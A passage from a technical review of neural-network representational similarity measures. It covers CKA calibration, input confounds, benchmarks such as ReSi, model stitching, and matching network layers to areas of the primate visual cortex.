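A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. The analyst can also report a p-value, calculated by counting the shuffled scores at least as high as the real one, adding one, and dividing by the number of shuffles plus one. In tests on random data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

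Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match also inflates similarity. The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one, so deeper models look more alike because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this with simulated models made of noise, whose best score rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair separately did not solve the problem. Their solution is to apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recompute every score, and record the maximum. Repeating this gives a threshold for the best match.

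### Which claims of convergence survived

Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images, using the best-matching pair of layers for each. The table shows how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

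| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10 per input) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 model pairs were still more similar than chance. The growth of overall geometric similarity with capability mostly disappeared, but the growth in shared neighbours remained. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between them.

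Shi and colleagues accept the result for neighbours but dispute the one for CKA. When CKA is reported as the maximum over layer pairs, its calibration threshold closely follows the pair with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the pair with the best score. If that dimension grows quickly with model size, calibration can erase or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In Pythia, where raw scores grew faster than the threshold, the correlation barely changed (0.93 to 0.89). When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept the same sign in all four families they tested.

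I find this objection persuasive within its scope, although the LLaMA-1 result comes from only three model sizes. The two papers also disagree about debiased CKA. In Shi and colleagues' data, calibration hardly changed its trend. Shi and colleagues measured trends within each model family, while Gröger and colleagues pooled three families, which may explain the difference. We still don't know whether overall geometry converges.

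### Boundaries within one network

Calibration can remove false boundaries caused by differences in layer width. Suppose two layers of d units each would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs, and their activations are white noise apart from what they share. By the same counting argument as before, their ordinary CKA with n inputs is about (0.25n + d) / (n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.30 for layers of 64 units and 0.85 for layers of 4,096. A network that widens with depth, as many convolutional networks do, could therefore show a bright square over its late layers only because those layers are wider. Subtracting the chance score and rescaling returns 0.25 in both cases.

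Calibration can't test whether a boundary is real. Shuffling simulates two unrelated layers, but the layers of one network are related because each computes its activations from those of the layer before. Nearly every pair will therefore score higher than the shuffled pairs, including pairs on opposite sides of a boundary and pairs in a network that has no boundaries.

The test helps little in the earlier example of a 12-layer network that adds one equal feature per layer. The first and last layers have effective dimensions of 1 and 12, so with 1,000 inputs the chance score between them is √12 / 999, or about 0.003. Calibration changes no score on the map by more than about 0.01, and the segmentation algorithm would still make its false cut after the first layer.

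Testing a boundary requires a different comparison, with networks that change gradually and have no stages. The test could follow the method for best-matching layers, which applies every step of the analysis, including the selection, to the null data. The analyst would generate similarity maps from the gradual networks, run the same segmentation on each map, and record how sharply similarity drops at the best cut. A real boundary should have a larger drop than nearly all of these.

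Shuffling is valid only if the rows are interchangeable, which is a problem for language models when each token has its own row, because tokens from one text resemble one another. Shuffling them individually destroys that resemblance and can set the threshold too low. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups, such as exchanging whole blocks.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

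Shuffling also does not correct for similarity between the inputs themselves. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first few layers of any image network, whatever the network has learned. Two networks can therefore agree on which photographs are similar even if they have learned different things. This agreement disappears when the inputs are shuffled, so it is not part of the chance baseline and the calibrated score still includes it.

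In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by separately adding large random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet. On 20 small photographs, the CKA between the first layers of the two random networks was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the first layers of the original network and a copy trained further on similar photographs.

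Their correction starts from a third table, K⁰, which holds the similarities between the raw inputs. For each layer, they find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits the layer's own table K and subtract it:

K′ = K − αK⁰, where α = Σᵢⱼ K⁰ᵢⱼKᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²

The adjusted table may have negative eigenvalues, which no set of activations could produce, so the method removes them before computing CKA as usual. The random networks then scored 0.43 and the trained ones 0.72, the expected order. Some of the original 0.99 was probably small-sample bias, since it came from only 20 images and the ordinary estimator.

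In a larger test, Cui and colleagues used the whole CIFAR-10 test set to compare a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They checked how many of the 50 pairs were significantly more similar than two random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA showed this for none of the pairs when the random networks were made by adding noise, and for 28 percent when they were made by shuffling weights. Deconfounded CKA showed it for all 50 pairs with both kinds of random network, but for almost none from the fifth block on. Deconfounded CKA also still matched each layer to its counterpart in networks trained from different random weights, so the correction does not simply discard what the layers have learned.

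Within one network, this kind of confounding can produce an early segment. If the first six layers all preserve the similarities between the raw images, they will also resemble one another, and the segment will end where those similarities fade. Recomputing the map after deconfounding would show how much of the segment comes from the input similarities. That part may still matter, because the network may well use those similarities.

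The correction is weaker in deep layers, where the influence of the inputs may no longer be a simple multiple of their similarity table. Cui and colleagues tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead, which helped them detect trained networks in deeper blocks. This seems useful for studying stages, because what remains is closer to what each layer adds. But it also discards information built up over all the earlier layers, and they warn that the score eventually stops reflecting what the networks do.

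### Networks that use different features

The inputs can also make two different computations look alike. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues discuss the contradictory results RSA has produced, especially in comparisons between primate vision and neural networks. Their simulations for a 2024 workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, easily produced high RSA scores between two systems that classify objects in different ways.

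Confounded inputs can make networks that represent different features look similar. Suppose one network has a single unit that represents only the object in a photograph, and another has a single unit that represents only the setting. On the four balanced photographs used earlier, their CKA is 0. Now take 50 cars, 45 of them outdoors, and 50 dogs, 45 of them indoors. The two features have a correlation of 0.8, and CKA between single units is the square of their correlation, so it rises to 0.64 although neither network has changed. With more than two categories, RSA can give a high score even when the features don't correspond, as long as categories with similar shapes also tend to have similar backgrounds, because RSA compares only the pattern of distances.

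Dujmović and colleagues therefore want more RSA studies that manipulate the images on theoretical grounds. For the cars and dogs, that would mean photographing each in both settings. The same applies to a map of one network, because if two features occur together in every input, layers that switch from one to the other can appear as a single segment.

Balanced inputs don't remove every bias. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a string of bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks were perfectly accurate on both for new strings, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. With only the layer's top two principal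 components, a network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

Learning order explained part of the gap, since teaching the hard feature first narrowed it, but the easy feature still dominated. Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also had less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. However, some ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Training with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, a common method, also slightly favoured the hard feature.

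Lampinen and colleagues then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Some networks appeared more similar to networks that computed entirely different features than to others that computed the same ones. This is the variance weighting described earlier, but in networks that nobody designed to produce this effect. A map could therefore show no change in the layers that do the most difficult computation.

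### How results shift with the dataset and the formula

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much similarity scores depend on the choice of images. They computed CKA between 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets. Scores were fairly stable for pairs with very high or very low average similarity, but varied considerably across datasets for pairs in the middle. Relative similarities were most consistent across datasets among models trained without labels, and less consistent among models trained to classify images. The study compared one layer per model, so it doesn't show how far a boundary between segments of layers would move with a different dataset. But intermediate scores are common at these boundaries, so a change of dataset could matter most there.

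Dataset size also affects neighbour measures, but differently from CKA. Shi and colleagues counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model shared. As the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384, the median share fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. In a larger set, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the image, so the measure tests agreement on finer distinctions. The share hardly changed for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights. Setting the number of neighbours to a fixed proportion of the dataset, instead of a fixed number, made scores from different dataset sizes much more comparable.

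Preprocessing can matter as much. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the correlation between model size and chance-corrected CKA at middle depth was 0.70 when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1, and −1.00 when they skipped the clipping.

Two papers that both report "CKA" may not be comparable, because the name covers different calculations. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 distinct versions in five published code packages. The versions differ in how they compare two inputs, whether and how they correct for bias, and whether they report the cosine or its angle. They gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets, and no simple conversion turns all of them into one another. The test datasets had only 40 inputs each, which exaggerates the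 effect of the bias correction.

### Checks for a claimed stage

Anyone who uses a similarity map to claim that a network has a processing stage should first recompute the map with debiased CKA and report the number of inputs, the preprocessing and the exact formula. If a boundary fades after debiasing, it probably came from a change in width or effective dimension. If the boundary is in the early layers, they should also recompute the map with input similarity subtracted.

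The next check is to compare the results with those from networks that have no stages. An untrained network of the same design is easy to run, but it changes too little from layer to layer to be a demanding test, as Pandey and colleagues' control showed. A simulated running sum, with updates about the same size as the real network's, is a more demanding test because it produces segments even though it has no stages.

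The boundary should also reappear with new inputs. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* provides methods for RSA that treat the inputs as a random sample, so that conclusions extend beyond the set used. A simple version for a similarity map is to divide 5,000 inputs into ten separate sets of 500, find the boundary in each, and report how much its position varies. Drawing inputs with replacement is riskier, because two copies of an input have identical representations in any given layer, which raises all the similarity scores. Separate sets from one dataset still share its confounds, so at least one set should come from another dataset or separate features that usually occur together.

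Finally, a second measure should also find the boundary, and it needs to ignore different things than CKA does. Ciernik and colleagues found that average scores from linear CKA, a nonlinear version of CKA and RSA were highly correlated across pairs of models, so agreement among those three adds little evidence. A measure based on shared nearest neighbours is a better choice because it ignores large distances. The analyst needs a specially trained probe to find a feature with very little variance, such as whether a sum is odd or even.

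## Benchmarks that score the measures against known differences

For a similarity measure to reveal processing stages, its score should drop when a network starts to do something different and stay high when it doesn't. Testing this requires pairs of representations whose difference is known in advance. Several benchmarks provide such pairs, but each makes its own assumption about which representations should be alike.

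### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test alongside CKA. When two copies of a network are trained from different random weights, each layer in the first should score as most similar to the layer at the same position in the second. They ran the test on ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right about one time in ten.

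| Measure | Layers matched correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| SVCCA, squared correlations | 15.1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 |
| CCA, squared correlations | 10.6 |
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 |

Most of CKA's success depends on its denominator. The numerator alone, which grows with the variance of both layers, matched only 22.2 percent.

CKA's lead also depends on the kind of network. Kornblith and colleagues found that all the measures did reasonably well on transformer encoders and that linear CKA was not the best. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) repeated the test with ten copies each of a ResNet and a small vision transformer. CKA matched 96 percent of layers in the ResNet but only 35 percent in the transformer.

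A high score on this test shows that a measure is sensitive to depth, but not necessarily to stages. If two copies of the earlier network, which adds one equal, uncorrelated feature per layer, learn the same features in the same order, CKA is exactly 1 between layers at the same position and lower for every other pair. It therefore matches every layer correctly, even though neither copy has stages.

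If a 12-layer network has three perfect segments of four layers each, its representation changes only at the first layer of each segment. The four layers within a segment are identical, so any measure comparing two copies of the network can match them only by chance and gets 25 percent right. The test therefore gives higher scores when representations drift smoothly than when they form the clearest possible segments.

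### Scoring a measure against changes in accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a representation can be used for and ignore changes that don't.

They first tried this informally on BERT. Projection-weighted CCA put layer 7 of one training run farther from layer 7 of another run than from any other layer in its own network, so it was too sensitive to the random starting weights. CKA did better, but it failed when they deleted information. They removed the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, smallest first, and noted when each measure's distance from the original exceeded its usual distance between two training runs. They also trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. Its accuracy started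 at 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance.

| Measure | Components deleted before it noticed | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected a change in BERT's 768-unit layers only when about 23 components remained. The earlier problem with the deleted 0.1y therefore also occurs in a real language model.

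The full benchmark replaces these informal tests with a correlation. For each set of representations, Ding and colleagues used the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. They then checked whether representations at a greater measured distance from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. Some tests used a probe's accuracy, and others used the whole model's accuracy on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those it was trained on. The table gives the rank correlations for most of the tests. It has no projection-weighted CCA results for the image tests because there were fewer images than units.

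| What varied | Accuracy used | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: training run and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: training run and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning run | Model, misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Model, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
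| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Model, numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet: training run and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet: training run | Model, corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

CKA ranked first when depth varied and last when information was removed. Projection-weighted CCA showed roughly the opposite pattern. Procrustes was usually close to the best measure, so Ding and colleagues judged it the most consistent, although its average over the language tests was only slightly higher than CKA's (0.58 against 0.56). None of the measures did well on the last two out-of-distribution tests for language or on the corrupted images. Of the benchmark's 30,480 examples, 26,600 belong to the corrupted-image test, so the more encouraging results come from much smaller sets.

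The result for misleading sentence pairs also raises a doubt about layer matching. The fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences but very different accuracy on misleading ones, and all three measures partly detected this difference using only ordinary sentences. So some differences between training runs are real differences in behaviour, and a layer-matching test can penalise a measure for detecting them.

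The deletion test matters most for similarity maps. Reading a bright square in a CKA map as evidence that little changes across those layers assumes that CKA detects lost information, and CKA did worst on this test.

### ReSi and the search for a best measure

The largest comparison so far is Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*. It applies six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). The tests check whether a measure can:

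- track differences in accuracy between models that differ only in their random seed
- track differences in those models' individual predictions
- separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or fully random ones
- separate models by how far they could rely on a shortcut, an artificial feature that gives away the label
- separate models trained with different amounts of data augmentation, such as altered copies of the inputs
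- give lower scores to layers that are farther apart in one network

No measure was consistently best. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares sets of nearest neighbours, ranked first for images. Projection-weighted CCA ordered the layers of one BERT model by distance with a correlation of 1.00, but those of a ResNet with a correlation of only 0.11. Preprocessing also changed the results. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first rescale each representation to a standard size scored 0.49 and 0.86 at recognising BERT models trained on random labels.

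Only the layer-distance test compares layers within a network, so it looks the most relevant to stages. When one pair of layers lies between another pair, the test requires the inner pair to score at least as high as the outer pair. The network that adds one equal feature per layer satisfies this for every pair, because its CKA depends only on the ratio of the two layers' depths. A network with three sharp segments can also satisfy it, so passing the test doesn't show whether a measure would distinguish the two networks.

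A measure can also fail the test because it describes a network correctly. CKA fails in the earlier example of a network that multiplies y by 30 and later divides it by 30, because the layers before the multiplication exactly match those after the division but not the layers in between. Skip connections can also make distant layers more similar than nearby ones. Klabunde and colleagues controlled for them, but a network without skip connections may still return to an earlier geometry.

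The other five tests use only the last hidden layer. They show whether a measure can separate models. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that two models with identical behaviour may still work differently inside.

Other benchmarks rank the measures differently. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well measures separate known families of models. RSA, which didn't stand out in ReSi, did best, and measures that allow a more flexible fit between units did worse. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that RSA, linear CKA and a measure that matches individual units were the most reliable at recovering model families and brain regions. But models from different families differ in design and training, so a measure can separate them without detecting any difference in what they compute.

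Khaous and Wisniewski's *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) compared models with the acoustic arrangement of vowels rather than only with one another. This arrangement can be worked out from the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, without any neural network. Across 15 languages, the median RSA score with this arrangement was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple spectral features and 0.50 for untrained networks.

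RSA, CKA and Procrustes agreed on the direction and rough size of the gap between pretrained models and spectral features, which was about 0.05. Changing the set of vowels, but not their number, moved the gap by 0.15 on average. At least in this setting, the choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher takes the early layers of a sending network and the late layers of a receiving network, freezes both, and joins them with a small trainable map, usually affine (a linear map plus a constant shift). If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiving network on its own, the two representations count as functionally similar.

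There are two common ways to train the map. Task training adjusts it until the combined network gives the right answers. Direct matching fits the map's output as closely as possible to the receiving network's own activations, without using the answers.

Balogh and Jelasity compared both with the usual similarity measures. They tested whether each method could match a layer to its counterpart in another training run, and whether it rated a layer as most similar to itself. The table gives the percentage of layers each method identified correctly.

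| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Stitching, task training | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Stitching, direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |

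Task-trained stitching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. It also gave high scores to very distant layers of the same network, so being able to stitch an early layer to a late one doesn't show that they belong to the same stage. Balogh and Jelasity argue that the trained map produces activations that the receiving network would never produce itself but that still lead to the right answer. They recommend direct matching as a compromise, though CKA is still better at finding counterparts in this table.

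Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they have little in common. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale and another to name plain patches of colour. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, training and testing the map between them on the colour patches. The combined network was 100 percent accurate, while the digit network had scored 99 percent on its own task. Stitching also worked when they replaced the sending network with random noise arranged in ten clusters, one per class. They also stitched together a network trained on photographs and one trained on bird song.

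At the last layer, simple algebra explains the result with noise. An affine map can usually send ten cluster centres in a space of nine or more dimensions to any ten chosen positions, so it can place each cluster where the receiving network gives the desired answer. This depends only on which cluster an input belongs to, so the sending network could have used any feature to form the clusters.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, offer a partial remedy. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sending network represents it almost exactly as it represents the image. They then train the map on these synthetic inputs to reproduce the receiving network's own responses to them. If both networks ignore the same differences, the receiving network responds to each synthetic input much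 as it does to the original image, and the map still works on ordinary images. If they rely on different features, the map learns the wrong responses and fails on ordinary images.

With this method, agreement between a normally trained network and one that had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel indicating the class fell to chance, whereas ordinary stitching had found high similarity in the deeper layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that no independent standard of functional similarity exists, so they had to judge the method by whether its results were intuitively reasonable.

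CKA and stitching are related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that an alignment score from the same family as CKA can bound the error after stitching. In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) trained a model to predict similarity scores, including CKA, from network weights alone. Its predictions also identified useful places to stitch, although it wasn't trained on any stitching results. So similarity scores carry information about which layers can be stitched together, but Smith and colleagues' results show that successful stitching is weak evidence of a shared computation.

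### Testing on networks with known stages

None of these benchmarks contains networks whose stage boundaries are known, and no published test appears to score CKA or RSA on finding such boundaries. Such a test could be built with RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) reports that Tracr's creators proposed using compiled models to check whether interpretability tools give correct explanations.

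Compiled weights look unlike those of trained networks, so *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 transformers trained to carry out the same computations as compiled ones, plus one based on a task studied in GPT-2. The training ensures that intervening on a component has the effect the program predicts, and it produces weights closer to those of ordinary trained networks. For each model, the benchmark records which attention heads and feed-forward modules carry out the computation. Grouping these components into stages would take further work.

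Compiled networks are unusual in ways that could distort a test of similarity measures. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the compiler often uses more layers than a program needs and that it keeps variables in perpendicular directions. A layer that does nothing leaves the residual stream unchanged, so it would join the segment before it regardless of what the program does next. Keeping variables perpendicular removes the overlap between features that makes real representations hard to read.

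Researchers could instead train a network on a task with known steps, but the network may solve it using different ones. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, generated artificial languages from grammars with four levels. They worked out an ideal network that predicts the next token in seven steps, three up the hierarchy and four down, with one step per layer. Transformers with eight layers developed representations much like those of the ideal network, and deeper ones spread the same profile over more layers. But a five-step shortcut also solves the task, and the transformers' representations resembled one solution or the other depending on the training data.

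A similarity map could fail to reveal processing stages even in the ideal network. On the way up through the network, each layer keeps all earlier results and adds one more. If those results were uncorrelated and had equal variance, CKA would show the smooth pattern of a running sum, with no sign that each layer performs a separate step. Doshi and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared translated sentences using nearest neighbours and did not look for boundaries.

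A good benchmark would need networks whose stages span several layers and have unequal lengths, so that cutting a network into equal parts would not score well. Its designers would have to use interventions to confirm that each stage does its intended job after training. They should also separately vary the scale of the features, the overlap between them and the number of idle layers, since each can move a boundary on the similarity map without changing the program the network runs.

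The benchmark would also need networks of the same depth with no stages, to measure how often a method finds boundaries that aren't there. The number and positions of boundaries need separate scores, because the map of Gao and colleagues' three-step arithmetic network had the right number of groups in the wrong places. The scores should also be compared with those of random cuts. In a 12-layer network with one boundary, a random cut lands within one layer of it up to 27 percent of the time, so a few successes would prove very little.

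## Matching network layers to areas of the visual brain

Neuroscientists had divided the visual brain into areas and ordered them long before anyone compared those areas with network layers. The brain is therefore a rare case where researchers can check a similarity measure against an order worked out by other means. Studies found that the early layers of image classifiers resemble early visual areas and the late layers resemble later areas, and many researchers concluded that networks and brains process images in the same sequence of stages.

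### The case for a hierarchy in the brain

The ventral stream is the chain of areas that primates use to recognise objects. It starts at the back of the brain with V1, the primary visual cortex, and continues through V2, V3 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A neuron in V1 responds to a simple feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, within a small part of the visual field called its receptive field. Farther along the stream, receptive fields are larger, and neurons can respond to a complex shape even when it moves or changes size.

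*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) lists several kinds of evidence for this order that don't use similarity scores. Felleman and Van Essen's classic hierarchy orders the areas by the cortical depths of the nerve fibres connecting each pair. Another ordering uses the minimum number of synapses, or connections between neurons, between each area and the eye. Experiments also provide causal evidence, since inactivating V1 sharply reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4. The areas also differ in how soon they respond to an image.

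These orderings don't agree completely. Counting synapses gives a much shallower hierarchy than the classic one, and neither hierarchy fully explains when areas respond. V3, for instance, starts responding before V2, although its receptive fields are larger. Features aren't neatly sorted by area either. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) found that orientation, a typical V1 feature, could be decoded from macaque brain scans at every level from V1 to IT. The overall order of the ventral stream has good support, but an area's place in it is only a rough guide to what the area represents.

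### How researchers assign a layer to an area

To match layers with areas, researchers show the same images to a person and to a network. Functional MRI measures the person's brain activity in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. With regression, the analyst fits a weighted sum of one layer's units to predict a voxel's responses, tests it on images left out of the fitting, and repeats this for every layer. The analyst then matches the voxel to the layer that predicts it best. With RSA, the analyst compares a whole brain area with each layer and matches the area to the layer with the highest score. With either method, researchers then check whether later areas match deeper layers.

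Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used regression to predict one person's brain responses to greyscale photographs from the layers of a neural network. They fitted the models on 1,750 photographs and tested them on another 120. The network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The layer that best predicted the responses was, on average, 1.8 for V1, 2.3 for V2, 3.0 for V4 and 4.9 for the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to objects.

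The typical correlation between predicted and measured responses fell from 0.51 in V1 to 0.30 in V4 and the lateral occipital complex. Only 13 percent of the 25,915 voxels had responses that were predicted well enough to analyse. The data came from one person, so they can't show how much the order in which layers match brain areas varies between people.

Güçlü and van Gerven also concluded that visual information travels mostly between neighbouring areas. They based this on the predicted responses of voxel groups, which were most closely related when the layers that best predicted them were next to each other. But the predictions come from the network's layers, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble one another whatever the brain does, so the network alone could have produced this pattern.

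Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, used RSA to compare a network's layers with both the location and the timing of brain activity. Fifteen people viewed 118 photographs of objects while the researchers recorded functional MRI and, separately, MEG, which tracks brain activity by the millisecond. The eight-layer network had been trained to recognise 683 kinds of object. Its lower layers matched only regions at the back of the brain, while its higher layers matched regions farther forward. Higher layers also tended to match later brain activity, with a rank correlation of 0.35 between a layer's number and the time of its best match.

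The forward regions included parts of the dorsal stream, a separate pathway that textbooks associate with locating things and acting on them. A single sequence of layers therefore matched two pathways, which fits poorly with the idea that each layer corresponds to one area of the ventral stream.

Cichy and colleagues tested what the match in timing depends on by training the same network architecture in different ways. An untrained network also resembled the brain, and it matched V1 better than the trained network did, but its layers matched the brain in reverse order over time (a correlation of −0.60). A network trained to recognise scenes had the usual order (0.44), whereas one trained on randomly labelled photographs had no order (0.01). This is good evidence that the order comes from learning real categories and not from depth alone, but it doesn't show which property of the learned layers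 matches the brain.

The journal version of the study, *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, notes that the dissimilarity tables of different layers correlate with one another. A brain region that matches one layer therefore tends to match others as well, and the best match may be only slightly better than the rest.

*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024) describes one interpretation, in which visual areas differ because they lie at different points along a single long computation. On this view, recognising an object takes many steps, and V1, V2 and V4 hold the intermediate results. A finding that earlier network layers best match earlier visual areas, and later layers later areas, fits this account, but it also fits several others.

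### Which networks follow the brain's order

If the order in which layers best match visual areas reflected stages that object recognition requires, networks that recognise objects well should show that order clearly. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Brain hierarchy score* on 29 networks, using scans of three people who had viewed 1,250 photographs. An earlier benchmark, Brain-Score, may not capture the order across layers because it averages a network's fit to V4, IT and behaviour, as the review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* (2023) points out.

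Nonaka and colleagues directly measured how well the order of a network's layers matches the order of areas in the visual brain. For each unit in a network, they found which of five brain regions, from V1 to the higher visual cortex, best predicted its activations. They then computed the rank correlation between the unit's layer and the region's position in the visual stream. They also found the layer that best predicted each voxel, computed the same correlation, and averaged the two to get a score. When they predicted one person's voxels from another person's brain activity, the score was 0.59, which they treat as a practical maximum.

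| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Brain hierarchy score | Special connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-R | 56 | 0.44 | Recurrent |
| AlexNet | 57 | 0.42 | None |
| Inception-v1 | 70 | 0.27 | Parallel branches |
| NASNet-Large | 83 | 0.17 | Parallel branches and skip connections |
| ResNet-152-v2 | 78 | 0.14 | Skip connections |

Across all 29 networks, the score had a correlation of −0.73 with accuracy. In networks with parallel branches, most layers contained similar proportions of units matching each region from V1 upwards. In networks with skip connections, the region that best matched the most units alternated between V1 and V3. So a network can recognise objects very well without following the brain's order, and the order in AlexNet probably depends a lot on its simple design.

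The choice of measure also affected which networks looked most like the brain. A network's accuracy correlated positively with how well regression predicted V4 (0.76) and the higher visual cortex (0.68), but negatively with its RSA similarity to the higher visual cortex (−0.57). Nonaka and colleagues say the reason is unclear. One possibility is that regression can give more weight to the units that resemble the brain, while RSA weights all of a layer's units equally.

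The order also depended on where the borders between brain regions were drawn. It appeared when the regions were mostly areas that neuroscientists had identified from other evidence. Nonaka and colleagues also redrew the ventral regions using a gradient in how brain activity fluctuates together at rest. With five or ten regions defined this way, the order nearly vanished, and the average score fell to 0.04 or less.

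### Best layers picked from nearly flat profiles

Choosing the best layer gives a definite answer even when all the layers match an area about equally well. Suppose the true correlation between an eight-layer network's predictions and voxel responses in V1 falls steadily from 0.307 at layer 1 to 0.300 at layer 8, and in a later area rises from 0.300 to 0.307. If each measured score has an independent error of about 0.01, the best layer for a single voxel is close to random. But averaged over many voxels, the best layer is about 3.7 in V1 and 5.3 in the later area. With thousands of voxels, this difference of 1.6 layers would be highly statistically significant, even though it reflects a difference in fit of only 0.007.

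The gap between V1 and V4 in Güçlü and van Gerven's data was 1.2 layers. Their profiles may have been much steeper than the ones in this example, but a reader can't tell from the averages alone. Judging steepness requires the score at every layer, with its uncertainty.

*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* reports full layer profiles and finds a gradient. It compares 37 vision and language models with brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes. Early visual areas best matched the shallowest layers of the vision models, and the lateral occipitotemporal cortex best matched the deepest. Across the whole cortex, the best-matching layer got deeper from back to front. However, a group of ventral regions involved in processing scene layout matched a wide range of depths, so a single best layer describes them poorly. The language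 models, which received captions instead of images, showed no gradient of this kind. Their scores were already above zero in the first layer, then rose and levelled off.

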